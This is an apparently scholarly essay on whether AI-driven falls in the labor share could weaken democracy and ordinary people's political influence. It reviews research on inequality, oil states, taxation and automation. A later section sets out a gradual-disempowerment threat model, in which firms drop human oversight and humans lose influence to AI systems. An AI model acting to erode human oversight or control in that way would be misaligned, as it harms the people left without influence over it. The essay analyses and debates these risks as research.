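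Haggard and Kaufman (2012), in *Inequality and Regime Change*, describe Acemoglu and Robinson's theory of how democracy can arise. A ruling elite that fears a revolt can promise higher spending, but people know it may break the promise once the threat has passed. Giving them the vote makes the promise more credible, because democracy is hard to take away. In this theory, people gain rights because they can threaten the elite. Their work matters only if it helps them organize a threat, for example through a general strike.

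Houle's *Inequality and Democracy* (2009) tests these theories using capital's share of income in manufacturing, a measure that closely matches the labor share. It finds that higher inequality makes democracies more likely to fall back into dictatorship but has no net effect on whether dictatorships become democratic. The lack of a net effect makes sense if inequality both encourages the poor to push for democracy and makes the rich more afraid of it.

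The result suggests that a falling labor share could endanger democracy itself, but it may not apply to rich countries. Adam Przeworski and several co-authors report that no democracy richer than Argentina was in 1975 had collapsed by the end of the twentieth century. The breakdowns in Houle's data therefore come from poorer countries, often ones where the army could seize power.

The mechanism is also in doubt. Haggard and Kaufman read the history of every transition to and from democracy between 1980 and 2000 in two standard datasets. Even with a generous definition of distributive conflict, they found it between elites and the masses in only 55 to 58 percent of transitions to democracy and less than a third of reversals. In reversals, it was more common for one part of the elite to push out another, or for the conflict to cut across class lines. In several cases, populists who promised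 the poor more redistribution overthrew democracy.

In recent decades, elected leaders have been a greater threat to democracy than generals. In *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, Rau and Stokes (2024) studied 92 democracies from 1995 to 2020. They counted a country as eroding when its leader weakened the courts or legislature and also weakened the checks from voters, journalists and civil society. This happened 23 times in 22 countries.

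They predicted erosion from the Gini index of income after taxes and benefits, on a scale from 0 to 100. In any given year, a country as equal as Sweden, at 26.4, had a 4 percent chance of being in a period of erosion. The chance was 8.4 percent for a country as unequal as the United States, at 38.4, and 31 percent for one as unequal as South Africa. These figures count every year of a period of erosion, not only the year it begins. Periods lasted nine years on average, so a country that starts to erode is counted many times.

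Rau and Stokes found an association between inequality and democratic erosion in more than 100 versions of their analysis, including ones that compared each country with itself over time. Older democracies were no safer than young ones, and it was uncertain whether national wealth protected against erosion. Wealth inequality predicted erosion slightly better than income inequality did. Inequality probably contributes to erosion partly by increasing political polarization, since people who despise the other party are more willing to excuse a leader who breaks the rules. But inequality still predicted erosion after Rau and Stokes controlled for polarization.

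As a rough calculation, if income from capital is much more concentrated than income from work, with an index of 90 instead of 40, moving 5 percent of national income from labor to capital would raise the overall Gini index by about 2.5 points. By Rau and Stokes's estimate, this would raise the risk for a country like the United States from 8.4 to about 9.8 percent. A decline in the labor share as large as the American one since 2000 would therefore increase the risk only slightly, and taxes would probably offset part of the increase.

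Other researchers are less convinced that inequality harms democracy. *Economic Structure and Democracy* (Mondal, Das and Jha, 2025) tests the labor share directly. Across 101 countries, a labor share 10 points higher went with a democracy score between half a point and one point higher on a ten-point scale. When the study followed countries over time and accounted for their past scores, the effect was small and statistically insignificant. The paper's conclusion describes this effect as significant, which its results do not support. The over-time model is also unreliable. One version implies that democracy scores drift ever further from where they started, so the insignificant result is not strong evidence that the labor share has no effect.

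The blog post *Does inequality undermine democracy?* found no meta-analysis of the subject and describes individual studies as "uncomfortably mixed". One 2015 study found very little effect of income inequality on the level of democracy once it allowed for causation in both directions. Schechtl (2025) also calls the research inconclusive, partly because most of it compares whole countries and looks at income instead of wealth. Rau and Stokes measure recent erosion better, and they compare each country with itself over time, which makes a purely accidental correlation less likely. They are probably right about which democracies are in danger, but it is less certain that reducing inequality would protect them.

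### Survival is not the same as influence

Houle, Haggard and Kaufman, and Rau and Stokes all study whether democratic institutions survive. A country can keep those institutions while its government grows less attentive to most citizens, which is the kind of decoupling Kulveit and colleagues fear. In *Does economic inequality breed political inequality?*, Houle (2018) distinguishes the survival of democracy from the balance of political power between rich and poor, and notes that little research has examined how economic inequality affects that balance. He argues that economic inequality should make the balance less equal, in dictatorships as well as democracies.

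Democracy can also erode without the economic neglect that the participation argument predicts. Rau and Stokes note that incomes became more equal under Evo Morales in Bolivia and Rafael Correa in Ecuador, both of whom weakened democracy. Viktor Orbán in Hungary and Narendra Modi in India favored more generous spending than rival parties on the right. People under such leaders may get benefits they want while losing the means to remove a government that stops providing those benefits.

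Boix's theory suggests that democracy may survive because it is less responsive. If the rich can easily move their money abroad, they have less to fear from majority rule because the majority cannot tax them heavily, so they may accept elections. By this reasoning, mobile capital makes democracy safer but redistribution weaker, and a study that measured only democratic survival would miss the weaker redistribution.

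### Soldiers and pupils before voters

We can use history to test more directly whether states serve people because they need them. Many states had to raise armies and train workers before most of their people could vote. If this need matters, these states should have done some useful things for their people anyway.

The spread of mass schooling seems to fit the idea that a population's economic weight affects its political weight. In *The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education* (2021), Agustina Paglayan used data on 109 countries over two centuries and found that democratization had, on average, little or no effect on primary school enrollment. In most countries that became democratic, a majority of children already had access to primary school before democratization. Votes therefore cannot explain most of the expansion.

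But a government can need people without serving their interests. Paglayan emphasizes that rulers used schools to teach obedience and loyalty, which may have mattered more to them than training skilled workers. Children learned to read whatever the rulers' motive. A state that no longer feared disorder, or could prevent it more cheaply, might have less reason to pay for schooling.

Military service more clearly separates the effect of people's votes from the effect of the state's dependence on them. In *Democracy, War, and Wealth*, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage (2012) studied inheritance taxes from 1816 to 2000. They found little evidence that governments taxed large fortunes more after extending the vote, but very strong evidence that governments did so after mobilizing mass armies. The participation argument would predict this result if ordinary men had become more valuable to the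 state.

Scheve and Stasavage prefer an explanation based on fairness. When poor men had to risk their lives, many people thought that the rich should sacrifice some of their wealth. That idea could persuade voters and politicians even if soldiers never threatened to stop fighting. Inheritance taxes are also only one policy, and a world war affects a country in so many ways that it is hard to isolate the effect of needing soldiers.

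### How taxes might give people influence

One way a state's need for tax revenue could affect policy is by giving its ruler a financial reason to spend on the public. For example, a ruler could spend $1 million on schools that will eventually raise people's wages by $3 million. If the state takes 40 percent of wages in tax, the ruler gets back $1.2 million, so even a selfish ruler has a reason to build the schools. If the state's revenue comes from an oil field instead, the ruler gets nothing back, and the only reasons to build them would be kindness, fear of revolt or an election.

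Taxpayers may also be able to bargain, since a government that wants people to declare their income and pay willingly might offer them a say in how it spends the money. In *A Note on Taxation, Development, and Representative Government* (1985), Robert Bates and Da-Hsiang Donald Lien argued that rulers gave the most influence to people who could move or hide what the state wanted to tax. By this argument, merchants would have more influence than landowners because they could ship their goods elsewhere.

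This version of the theory is less encouraging for modern workers. Employers usually deduct income tax before paying wages, so employees have no easy way to withhold it. Most would also find it hard to leave the country. Even if wages bring in more tax than profits do, workers may have less leverage than investors, who can build their next factory abroad. A state's dependence on labor taxes shows how much revenue it would lose if work disappeared, but not how well workers can bargain.

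In *Does Taxation Lead to Representation?* (2004), Michael Ross used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 to test whether taxation makes governments more democratic. Governments tended to become more democratic when taxes were high compared with the services people received, but high taxes by themselves did not have this effect. People may therefore object less to taxes themselves than to getting too little in return.

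### The dispute over oil and democracy

Oil states are the best-known test because their governments can raise money without taxing many people. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Ross compared 113 countries and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after he accounted for income, religion and region. He estimated that being as dependent on oil as Angola or Kuwait were in 1995 lowered a country's score by about 1.5 points on a ten-point democracy scale.

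Ross found some support for three explanations. The first is that governments with oil revenue keep taxes low and spend generously, which reduces the demand for democracy. The second is that they can afford larger security forces. The third is that oil creates few jobs, so fewer people move into the industrial and service work that tends to help them organize. Only the first concerns taxes. The other two match different parts of the participation argument, which also covers the risk that governments will no longer need human soldiers or workers.

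Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the result in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Countries with oil differ from those without it in many ways, and some were dictatorships long before they produced any. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed countries over time, using data going back to 1800, to test whether they became less democratic as their income from oil and minerals grew. They found no such decline, and resource income was, if anything, associated with slightly more democracy.

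Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the long period Haber and Menaldo studied hid oil's effect on democracy. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the income from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalized the industry and began to collect the money themselves. Using Haber and Menaldo's data, Andersen and Ross found that oil did make a transition to democracy less likely after this change. Their explanation is plausible because the theory concerns how much oil money the government receives rather than how much oil the country has.

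David Wiens, Paul Poast and William Roberts Clark raised a different objection in *The Political Resource Curse* (2014). Most earlier studies used a single estimate of oil's effect for all countries, although oil might affect dictatorships and democracies differently. Using data on 166 countries from 1816 to 2006, they found that greater dependence on resources made dictatorships less likely to become democratic but had no noticeable effect on existing democracies.

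The evidence since the 1970s therefore supports the view that oil money helps dictators stay in power. It gives little reason to think that a well-established democracy will collapse when it no longer needs its citizens' taxes. Mondal and colleagues' study shows why people still disagree about the wider relationship between resource wealth and democracy. Countries that got 10 percentage points more of their GDP from natural resources had democracy scores about one point lower, but the link disappeared when they looked at changes over time.

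*Resolving the automation paradox* notes that mineral-rich economies often have low labor shares and poor democratic records, and that a monarch or a few oligarchs often control these economies. Norway, the usual counterexample, has neither problem. It was already a stable democracy with strong unions and capable public institutions when companies found its large oil deposits in 1969. In the comparison of northern European countries, Norway's policies responded to every income group, though more strongly to richer groups.

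Norway is also weaker evidence than it seems, because its government still relies on high taxes on wages and purchases. It puts oil revenue into an investment fund and, under its budget rule, plans to spend only about 3 percent of the fund's value each year. Norway shows that a democracy can manage enormous oil wealth well, but nobody knows whether its government would have treated citizens the same way if oil had replaced their taxes entirely.

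### Unearned money inside democracies

Studies of local governments are more useful for judging responsiveness, because elections continue while the source of money changes. In Brazil, the federal government gives towns more money when their population passes set thresholds. *The Political Resource Curse* (Fernanda Brollo, Tommaso Nannicini and colleagues, 2013) compared towns just above and just below these thresholds. The extra money increased corruption and lowered the education level of the candidates running against the mayor.

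Lucie Gadenne's *Tax Me, but Spend Wisely?* (2017) found that Brazilian towns that got better at collecting taxes used the extra revenue to provide more and better school facilities. Federal grants had no such effect. Together, the Brazilian studies are some of the best evidence that governments serve people better when people pay for them, although a town that gets better at collecting taxes may also get better at building schools.

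*Keeping the Public Purse* (2013), by Laura Paler, describes an experiment in Indonesia in which an information campaign led some residents to think of their district's money as taxes and others to think of it as a windfall. Those who thought of it as taxes were more willing to monitor the budget and act against the district's leader. But when residents also learned how the district spent its money, those in the windfall group became more active too. Open budgets might therefore replace some of the vigilance that taxes create.

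Dependence on natural resources seems to weaken political competition even in the United States. In *Lessons from Strange Cases* (2008), Ellis Goldberg, Erik Wibbels and Eric Mvukiyehe found that US states more dependent on oil and other resources had less competitive elections for governor. These states remained democratic, so the finding is closer to the slow decoupling that Kulveit and colleagues describe than anything in the research on dictatorships. However, it concerns competition between politicians, not whether policy follows public opinion.

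### How much governments rely on taxing work

Rich democracies are far from being rentier states. According to the US Congressional Budget Office, payroll taxes brought in about 35 percent of federal revenue in fiscal year 2024, and the individual income tax brought in almost half. The income tax also applies to dividends, capital gains and business profits. If about two thirds of income tax revenue comes from pay, taxes on work provide roughly two thirds of federal revenue. Including state and local governments, which depend more on sales and property taxes, lowers the share to about half of all tax revenue.

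According to European Commission figures, about half of the European Union's tax revenue also comes from labor, including social contributions by workers and their employers. Workers pay much of the tax on consumption too, so governments rely on workers' income for more than this share of revenue.

### What automation might do to European budgets

*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) simulates how automation would change tax revenue in the 27 EU countries. It estimates that governments tax labor income at 37 percent and capital income at 19.6 percent, so a government loses about 17 cents when a euro of income moves from a worker to an owner of capital.

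In their model, companies and public services carry out many tasks, and automation lets machines do some that only people could do before. Each newly automated task initially costs 20 percent less. The three scenarios below, which are not forecasts, raise the share of private-sector tasks that machines perform by 1, 5 and 10 percentage points. Public services automate half as fast. Bastani and colleagues consider a 1-point rise roughly equal to five to ten years of past change.

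| Rise in automated private-sector tasks | 1 point | 5 points | 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output | 2.2% | 12.3% | 28.0% |
| Fall in the labor share, in points | 0.9 | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| Change in the deficit if public services grow with demand | +0.17 | +0.87 | +1.77 |
| Change in the deficit if public services stay the same | −0.31 | −1.54 | −3.11 |

The deficits exclude interest payments and are percentages of the economy's total value added. The first two rows describe an economy where public services grow with demand. Output is slightly higher if public services do not grow with demand.

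In the 5-point scenario, moving income from labor to capital accounts for 0.79 of the 0.87-point increase in the deficit. The rest comes from public services becoming more expensive relative to other things, because teachers and nurses are harder to replace with machines and their pay has to keep up with wages elsewhere. In the model, wages would rise by about 3 percent in this scenario and output by 12 percent.

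The budget improves only if public services do not keep up with what people want as they become richer. In the 5-point scenario, the last two rows of the table differ by 2.4 percent of value added, which is a large financial reward for ignoring public demand. Governments could expand services by 7.3 percent without increasing the deficit, but people would want 11.3 percent more.

Bastani and colleagues do not predict how governments would respond. Governments could raise taxes on capital, or let pensions and other cash benefits grow more slowly than the economy. The model assumes that displaced workers find new jobs and that companies can get as much capital as they need at a fixed price. If the supply of capital is fixed instead, wages fall, although the deficit still grows in the 5-point scenario when services follow demand. If foreigners own the new machines, the deficit can grow even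 when services stay the same, because much of the income leaves the country.

The effect also varies by country. In Luxembourg and the Netherlands, the deficit grows by less than a third as much as in Greece or Slovakia, mainly because their tax rates on labor and capital are closer together. A government that taxed both at the same rate would lose no revenue directly when income moved from labor to capital, but it would still come to depend more on the owners of capital and less on workers.

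Even in the largest scenario, European governments would still depend heavily on taxes from workers. At current tax rates, taxes on labor would fall from about 19 to 16 percent of value added, while taxes on capital would rise from about 9 to 11 percent. Automation would therefore leave these governments short of money, whereas an oil state has plenty of money and little need for taxpayers. To resemble an oil state, European governments would first have to collect far more from the owners of the machines, who may be better than workers at resisting taxes.

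## What the evidence can and cannot show about AI

AI has probably had little to do with the fall in workers' share of income so far. The US labor share reached a record low in 2026, but most of the decline came before companies used AI much. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, thinks the recent productivity gains largely predate AI and came from a decade of ordinary automation, slower hiring after the pandemic and capital spending. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly found that AI's effects on productivity and jobs still appeared small in mid-2026, and that most firms used it lightly or not at all.

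In November 2026, Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr said there had been "relatively little displacement" of workers, according to Reuters (2026). He saw some evidence that AI was adding jobs, but also signs that it was replacing younger, less experienced workers in some sectors. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) suggests that AI's effects may be appearing as slower hiring rather than higher unemployment.

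### How much AI could have done already

Few large companies have built AI deeply into their business. In the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, the proportion that had done so rose from 1 percent in 2022 to 5.7 percent in 2025, according to *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026). About two thirds of the deep adopters were technology companies. Deep adopters were about 6 percent more profitable than companies without AI, but this may be because profitable companies had more money to spend on AI. AI use had no clear link to revenue per employee.

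Most studies that compare occupations more and less exposed to generative AI have found no clear loss of jobs. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) examines how large a loss these studies could have missed. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, US workers spent 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their working hours using generative AI. They reported that it saved them 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their hours, or roughly 36 minutes for every 100 minutes of use.

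If employers had turned all of that saved time into job cuts, employment would have fallen by about 0.36 percent for each 1 percent of work time spent using AI. Meng and Chen re-estimated two of the earlier comparisons and found that the data allowed losses of up to 0.39 percent in one and 0.45 percent in the other. Both comparisons are therefore consistent with every saved hour becoming a lost hour of employment, but they are also consistent with no loss.

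Even in this worst case, the effect on the whole economy would be small. If employers had cut 2.2 percent of all working hours while output and hourly pay stayed the same, the official labor share would have fallen by about 1.2 points, compared with the actual fall of at least 6 points since the 1990s. This upper limit is rough because it leaves out AI systems that run without a user and any effect of AI on pay.

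The most worrying results concern young workers. Meng and Chen cite research by Erik Brynjolfsson and co-authors that found a 19 percent employment gap for 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. But part of the gap appeared before generative AI, and the gap shrinks when the researchers account for education. Young workers in these occupations also lost ground around the recessions of 2001 and 2008. AI may well be hurting their prospects, but these data do not separate its effect from an ordinary hiring slump.

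AI could also lower the labor share without replacing any workers, by raising the profits of companies that sell chips and computing power. Carollo and colleagues found that data center construction had pushed up the prices of memory chips and other inputs. But much of this income goes abroad. Roytburg reports that US net imports of large computers, the category that includes AI servers, reached an annual rate of $450 billion, up from about $50 billion a year through 2023. Buying an imported server adds nothing to GDP, because GDP counts the purchase as investment and then subtracts the same amount as an import.

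Some economists doubt that the labor share has fallen recently. Prakken, a former chief US economist at S&P Global, finds no decline since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 "when correctly measured". Like DiSalvo and York, he corrects the measure by removing customs duties. The New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, finds a sharp fall after the pandemic, but shifts of activity between businesses contributed about as much to it as in earlier periods. AI is not needed to explain this pattern.

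### Common causes and timing

If AI has not caused the trends in labor share and political responsiveness, they matter to the AI debate only as a precedent. That precedent would require evidence that a fall in workers' share of income reduces their political influence.

The decline in labor share and the decline in political responsiveness could have a common cause. Suppose unions collapse in ten of twenty countries, which lowers the labor share there by 5 points and makes policy less responsive to ordinary people. Nothing changes in the other ten. The two declines would then occur in exactly the same countries, even if the labor share had no effect on policy. In that case, a forecast based on this correlation would wrongly predict less responsive policy in a country where AI took over many tasks but unions stayed strong. This possibility is realistic in the United States, where there is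 good evidence that union decline contributed to both trends.

The timing of the best-known evidence is also wrong, because Gilens found that influence was already unequal before most of the fall in workers' share. To support the participation argument, influence would have to become more unequal after the share fell, and only the northern European studies offer much evidence of growing inequality in influence. The effect may be still to come because institutions change slowly, but if the delay can be any length, no historical evidence could count against the argument.

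Evidence on the latest fall in the labor share will take years to arrive. Gilens checked whether governments acted on each proposal within four years, so a similar study of polls from 2026 could not be complete before the end of 2030. By then, AI may have changed the economy far more than it had at the time of the polls.

### Labor shares that nobody has observed

The official US labor share has stayed between about 53 and 66 percent since 1947, and even the measure that leaves out the self-employed is just below half. Daco does not think 50 percent is a floor. But the participation argument is about a future in which the share approaches zero, and no modern economy has come close to that.

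Very different theories can make the same predictions within the range of labor shares observed so far. The slopes below are invented, and they measure how much a proposal's chance of adoption changes with ordinary people's support for it.

| Labor share | 65% | 53% | 30% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence shrinks in step with the labor share | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Influence collapses once the share drops below 20% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
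| Elections preserve influence at any share | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If influence collapses only when the labor share falls below a very low threshold, past data cannot test the theory, because the share is still far above that threshold. The theory predicts no decline in influence yet, so finding none would not be reassuring. Finding a decline would not confirm the theory either, because something else must have caused it.

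The gradual version does predict a small decline by now, but it would be very hard to detect. Suppose that support typically varies by about 20 points from one proposal to the next and that the government adopts three in ten. Reliably detecting a fall in the slope from 0.54 to 0.44 would then take about 8,000 proposals before the fall and another 8,000 after it, and Gilens collected only about 80 a year.

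A threshold is plausible because powerful people may not change their behavior until they would gain from doing so. For example, if a government's backers could gain 10 percent of national income by ignoring the public, and people responded with a general strike, the backers would lose overall whether the strike stopped 90 percent of production or only 30 percent. They would benefit from ignoring the public once machines could keep more than 90 percent of production going. Policy would change only then, although people would have been losing leverage for a long time.

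Kulveit and colleagues list such thresholds among the open research questions. The threshold would probably vary by government and by policy. If so, early signs should appear where ignoring people is most profitable, and national averages could miss them.

### Better paid and easier to replace

The labor share and wages are poor indicators of how much an economy needs its workers. Yango's model shows how misleading wages can be. Its main version implies an elasticity of substitution between AI and labor of 2, so a 10 percent increase in AI lowers the labor share from 53 to about 52.5 percent. The table applies the same formula to much larger increases in AI, with other capital held fixed.

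| | Starting point | 10 times as much AI | 100 times as much AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor share | 53% | 37% | 19% |
| Wage | 1.00 | 1.13 | 1.42 |
| Output if everyone stopped working, as a share of normal output | 12% | 35% | 65% |

Workers earn 42 percent more in the last column than at the start, but a general strike would reduce output by 35 percent rather than 88 percent. People could become steadily richer while losing most of the leverage that, according to the participation argument, protects them. The calculation uses an assumed elasticity of 2 and starts with AI playing a larger role than it does today.

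### How far the trends should change a belief

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. It compares how likely the evidence would be if a claim were true with how likely it would be otherwise:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability if it is false)

Suppose that someone gives the participation argument a 20 percent chance of being right, which is odds of 0.25. They think the chance of seeing both a falling labor share and a political bias toward the affluent is 70 percent if the argument is right and 60 percent if it is wrong, since weaker unions, superstar firms and expensive campaigns could produce the same trends. Seeing both trends should then raise their odds to 0.25 × 0.7 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.29, which is a probability of about 23 percent.

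A more distinctive observation would change the argument's probability much more. If the observation had a probability of 0.5 when the argument is true and 0.1 when it is false, finding it would raise the argument's odds to 1.25 and its probability from 20 to 56 percent. Looking for it and not finding it would lower the argument's probability to 12 percent.

These numbers are invented, but any similar ones would also show that the trends support some versions of the argument more than others. Suppose the 20 percent is split equally between the gradual version and the threshold version. Suppose also that the trends had a probability of 0.8 if the gradual version is true and 0.6 if the threshold version is true. Given the trends, the probability of the gradual version rises from 10 to 13 percent, while that of the threshold version stays at about 10. The trends are therefore almost no evidence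 for or against a sudden loss of influence late in automation.

Related trends also should not count as separate evidence. Someone who treated union decline, low wages, high profits, lobbying and biased policy as five independent signs, each as strong as the one above, would reach 35 percent. If the same few causes produced all five, the right answer is much closer to 23 percent.

### Observations that would tell more

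A useful test needs a case in which being needed, having money and having a vote lead to different predictions about political responsiveness. The table lists some candidates.

| What to observe | If governments serve people because they need them | If votes or money matter more |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of well-off office workers whose tasks AI takes over | Falls even while they keep their savings | Stays about the same |
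| Responsiveness of counties that live on data center taxes | Falls | Stays about the same |
| Retirees' benefits as working people become easier to replace | Shrink | Hold up |
| Treatment of protesters after police forces automate | Worsens, even under elected governments | Depends on voters and courts |

Generative AI allows the first test of whether workers lose political influence because they can be replaced, since it affects office jobs that earlier machines did not. Industrial robots mainly replaced people who already had little money or political influence, so researchers could not easily tell whether being replaceable had reduced that influence further. Many lawyers and programmers have savings and connections, and vote regularly. If policy stopped following their preferences soon after AI took over their work, a lack of wealth or education would be a poor explanation.

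Researchers could also compare districts. Suppose the slope linking local opinion to legislators' votes falls from 0.40 to 0.30 in districts with many jobs exposed to AI and from 0.40 to 0.38 elsewhere. The extra fall of 0.08 would be distinctive evidence that the trends do not provide. A smaller fall in the exposed districts would be harder to interpret, because threatened workers may organize and win attention for a while, and a national government may still need their taxes even if their own district is declining.

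The oil question also applies to counties with data centers. Loudoun County, Virginia, collects a large part of its property tax from them. A county like this still holds elections but depends less on what its residents earn. If it began to ignore residents on schools or roads, and similar counties without data centers did not, that would support the participation argument. Residents' success at blocking new data centers does not answer this question, because they vote before the money arrives.

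Retirees are the most familiar group that votes but supplies little labor, and the US government treats them well. Social Security (the public pension program) and Medicare take up about a third of federal spending. When Congress raised the retirement age in 1983, it spared everyone aged about 45 or older, so the cut applied only to people with many working years ahead of them. A government that cared only about keeping economically useful people happy would have spared those workers and cut retirees' benefits instead.

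But votes may not be why governments pay pensions. Casey Mulligan, Ricard Gil and Xavier Sala-i-Martin compared 142 countries in *Do Democracies Have Different Public Policies than Nondemocracies?* (2004) and found no clear difference in pension spending between democracies and other states with similar incomes and populations. Workers in any country expect to grow old and want their parents looked after, so a government that needs workers has a reason to pay pensions. Whether votes alone would sustain that spending will be tested only if workers, like pensioners, are no longer needed.

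The experience of retirees is also relevant to the fear that people who live on government payments will lose their power. In *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), Andrea Campbell found that older Americans became more politically active as Social Security grew, because it gave them money, free time and a benefit to defend. Payments from an AI-funded government might create a similar constituency. Kulveit and colleagues would expect the opposite, since the government would no longer need the recipients or their working relatives.

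Qatar and the United Arab Emirates depend on foreign workers for most of their labor but give them few rights and no vote. Being needed is not enough to secure good treatment, at least when an employer can replace any one worker and the state can deport those who organize. Gulf citizens, whom the state hardly taxes, receive generous benefits but have little control over their rulers. This comparison weakens the claim that dependence on people is enough to make institutions serve them, though it fits the fear that people could remain comfortable after losing political influence.

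### Who would end up with the power

Kulveit and colleagues think that humans could eventually lose all influence. They expect companies that insist on human oversight to lose to rivals that do not, and states to face similar pressure from military and economic competition. Owners might keep their legal rights over machines whose decisions are too fast and complex for them to follow. They cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital does not secure power in a period of rapid growth. England's landed aristocrats held most of the wealth when the industrial revolution began, but they still lost ground to entrepreneurs.

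Critics such as Davidson expect power to concentrate in a small group of people instead. Owners might keep control of AI systems without following their work closely, much as most shareholders collect a company's profits and can replace its managers without knowing what it does from day to day. If the systems reliably did what their owners wanted, an owner could also ask them whether she was losing control and what to do about it. All humans would lose out only if owners, politicians and voters let wealth flow to purposes that none of them had chosen.

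This objection to the most extreme forecast is strong but not decisive, because an owner can hear good advice and still take the short-term profit, especially if competitors will. It is also little comfort to people who own nothing. The labor share would fall in the same way in both futures, so it cannot show which one is coming. Some of the other measures that Kulveit and colleagues propose could, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and how much money they spend without supervision.

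A more hopeful view is that elections will keep working, because people without jobs can still vote to tax those who own the machines. In the Meltzer and Richard model, the outcome depends heavily on how much influence voters keep. If the labor share in the earlier example fell to 10 percent, the median voter would earn 10 when the average income was 100, and would want a tax rate of 90 percent. That rate would waste a great deal, but the voter would end up with about 51. If the voter had only a tenth of the influence over the rate and the rich wanted no redistribution, the rate would be 9 percent and the voter would end up with about 18.

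Economic growth could make the difference harder to notice. If AI made the economy ten times larger, the voter with little influence would have about 177 in the same units, more than the average person had before. Such voters might not complain, but they could do little if the owners later decided to pay them less.

The 2026 midterms give this view some support, since Reuters reports that they swung partly on a backlash against the rapid AI buildout. But under the participation argument, elections should also work while the economy still needs voters, so the midterms cannot settle the disagreement. A better test would be an election held after a large group has lost its economic role.

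### What parliaments have said about AI and work

Politicians have begun to respond to AI, though mostly by promoting it. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) studied 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They used an AI model to find the 5,317 that connected AI with work and to classify what each speaker proposed. The model's judgments of relevance matched a human coder's in 97.8 percent of the cases checked. The share of speeches connecting AI with work rose from about one in 520 to one in 175 over the period.

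| Type of response | Part of all responses mentioned |
|---|---|
| Support for adoption and investment | 55.2% |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% |
| Training | 20.6% |
| Compensation, such as income support or shorter working hours | 2.3% |

When parties discuss AI, they hardly mention compensation, even though political economists generally expect technological disruption to produce demands for it. Parties instead disagree about whether to speed AI up or restrain it. About nine in ten radical-left speeches that took a clear view described AI as a threat to workers, while liberal, conservative and radical-right speeches mostly described it as an opportunity. Social democrats mentioned threat and opportunity about equally but still leaned toward promoting adoption. Speeches in favor of regulation were more often about copyright and the protection of creative industries (36 percent) than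 about the monitoring and management of workers by algorithms (13 percent).

Speeches about AI rarely mention compensation, but this is weak evidence of neglect, because few people have lost their jobs to AI so far. A parliament could also talk mostly about growth and still pass generous unemployment insurance when people needed it.

Earlier research found that workers at risk from automation are more likely to support radical right parties, but these parties do not present AI as a threat to those workers. They may be following other priorities of their voters, such as national strength, or they may expect to keep these voters anyway. In either case, many workers exposed to automation support parties that do not yet speak for them on the subject.

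Parties in government were somewhat more enthusiastic about AI than opposition parties, even after Chueri and Törnberg accounted for country, year and type of party. This fits both Lindblom's argument about governments' need for investment and the simpler explanation that ministers like to present their own policies as successful.

Surveys find public support for slowing or regulating AI, so parties may be less cautious than voters. Chueri and Törnberg do not claim to have shown such a gap, because the surveys cover different countries and years. They expect that visible job losses could still make compensation a major issue. If many people lost work to AI and wanted income support, but parties still said almost nothing about it, the gap would be much harder to attribute to timing.
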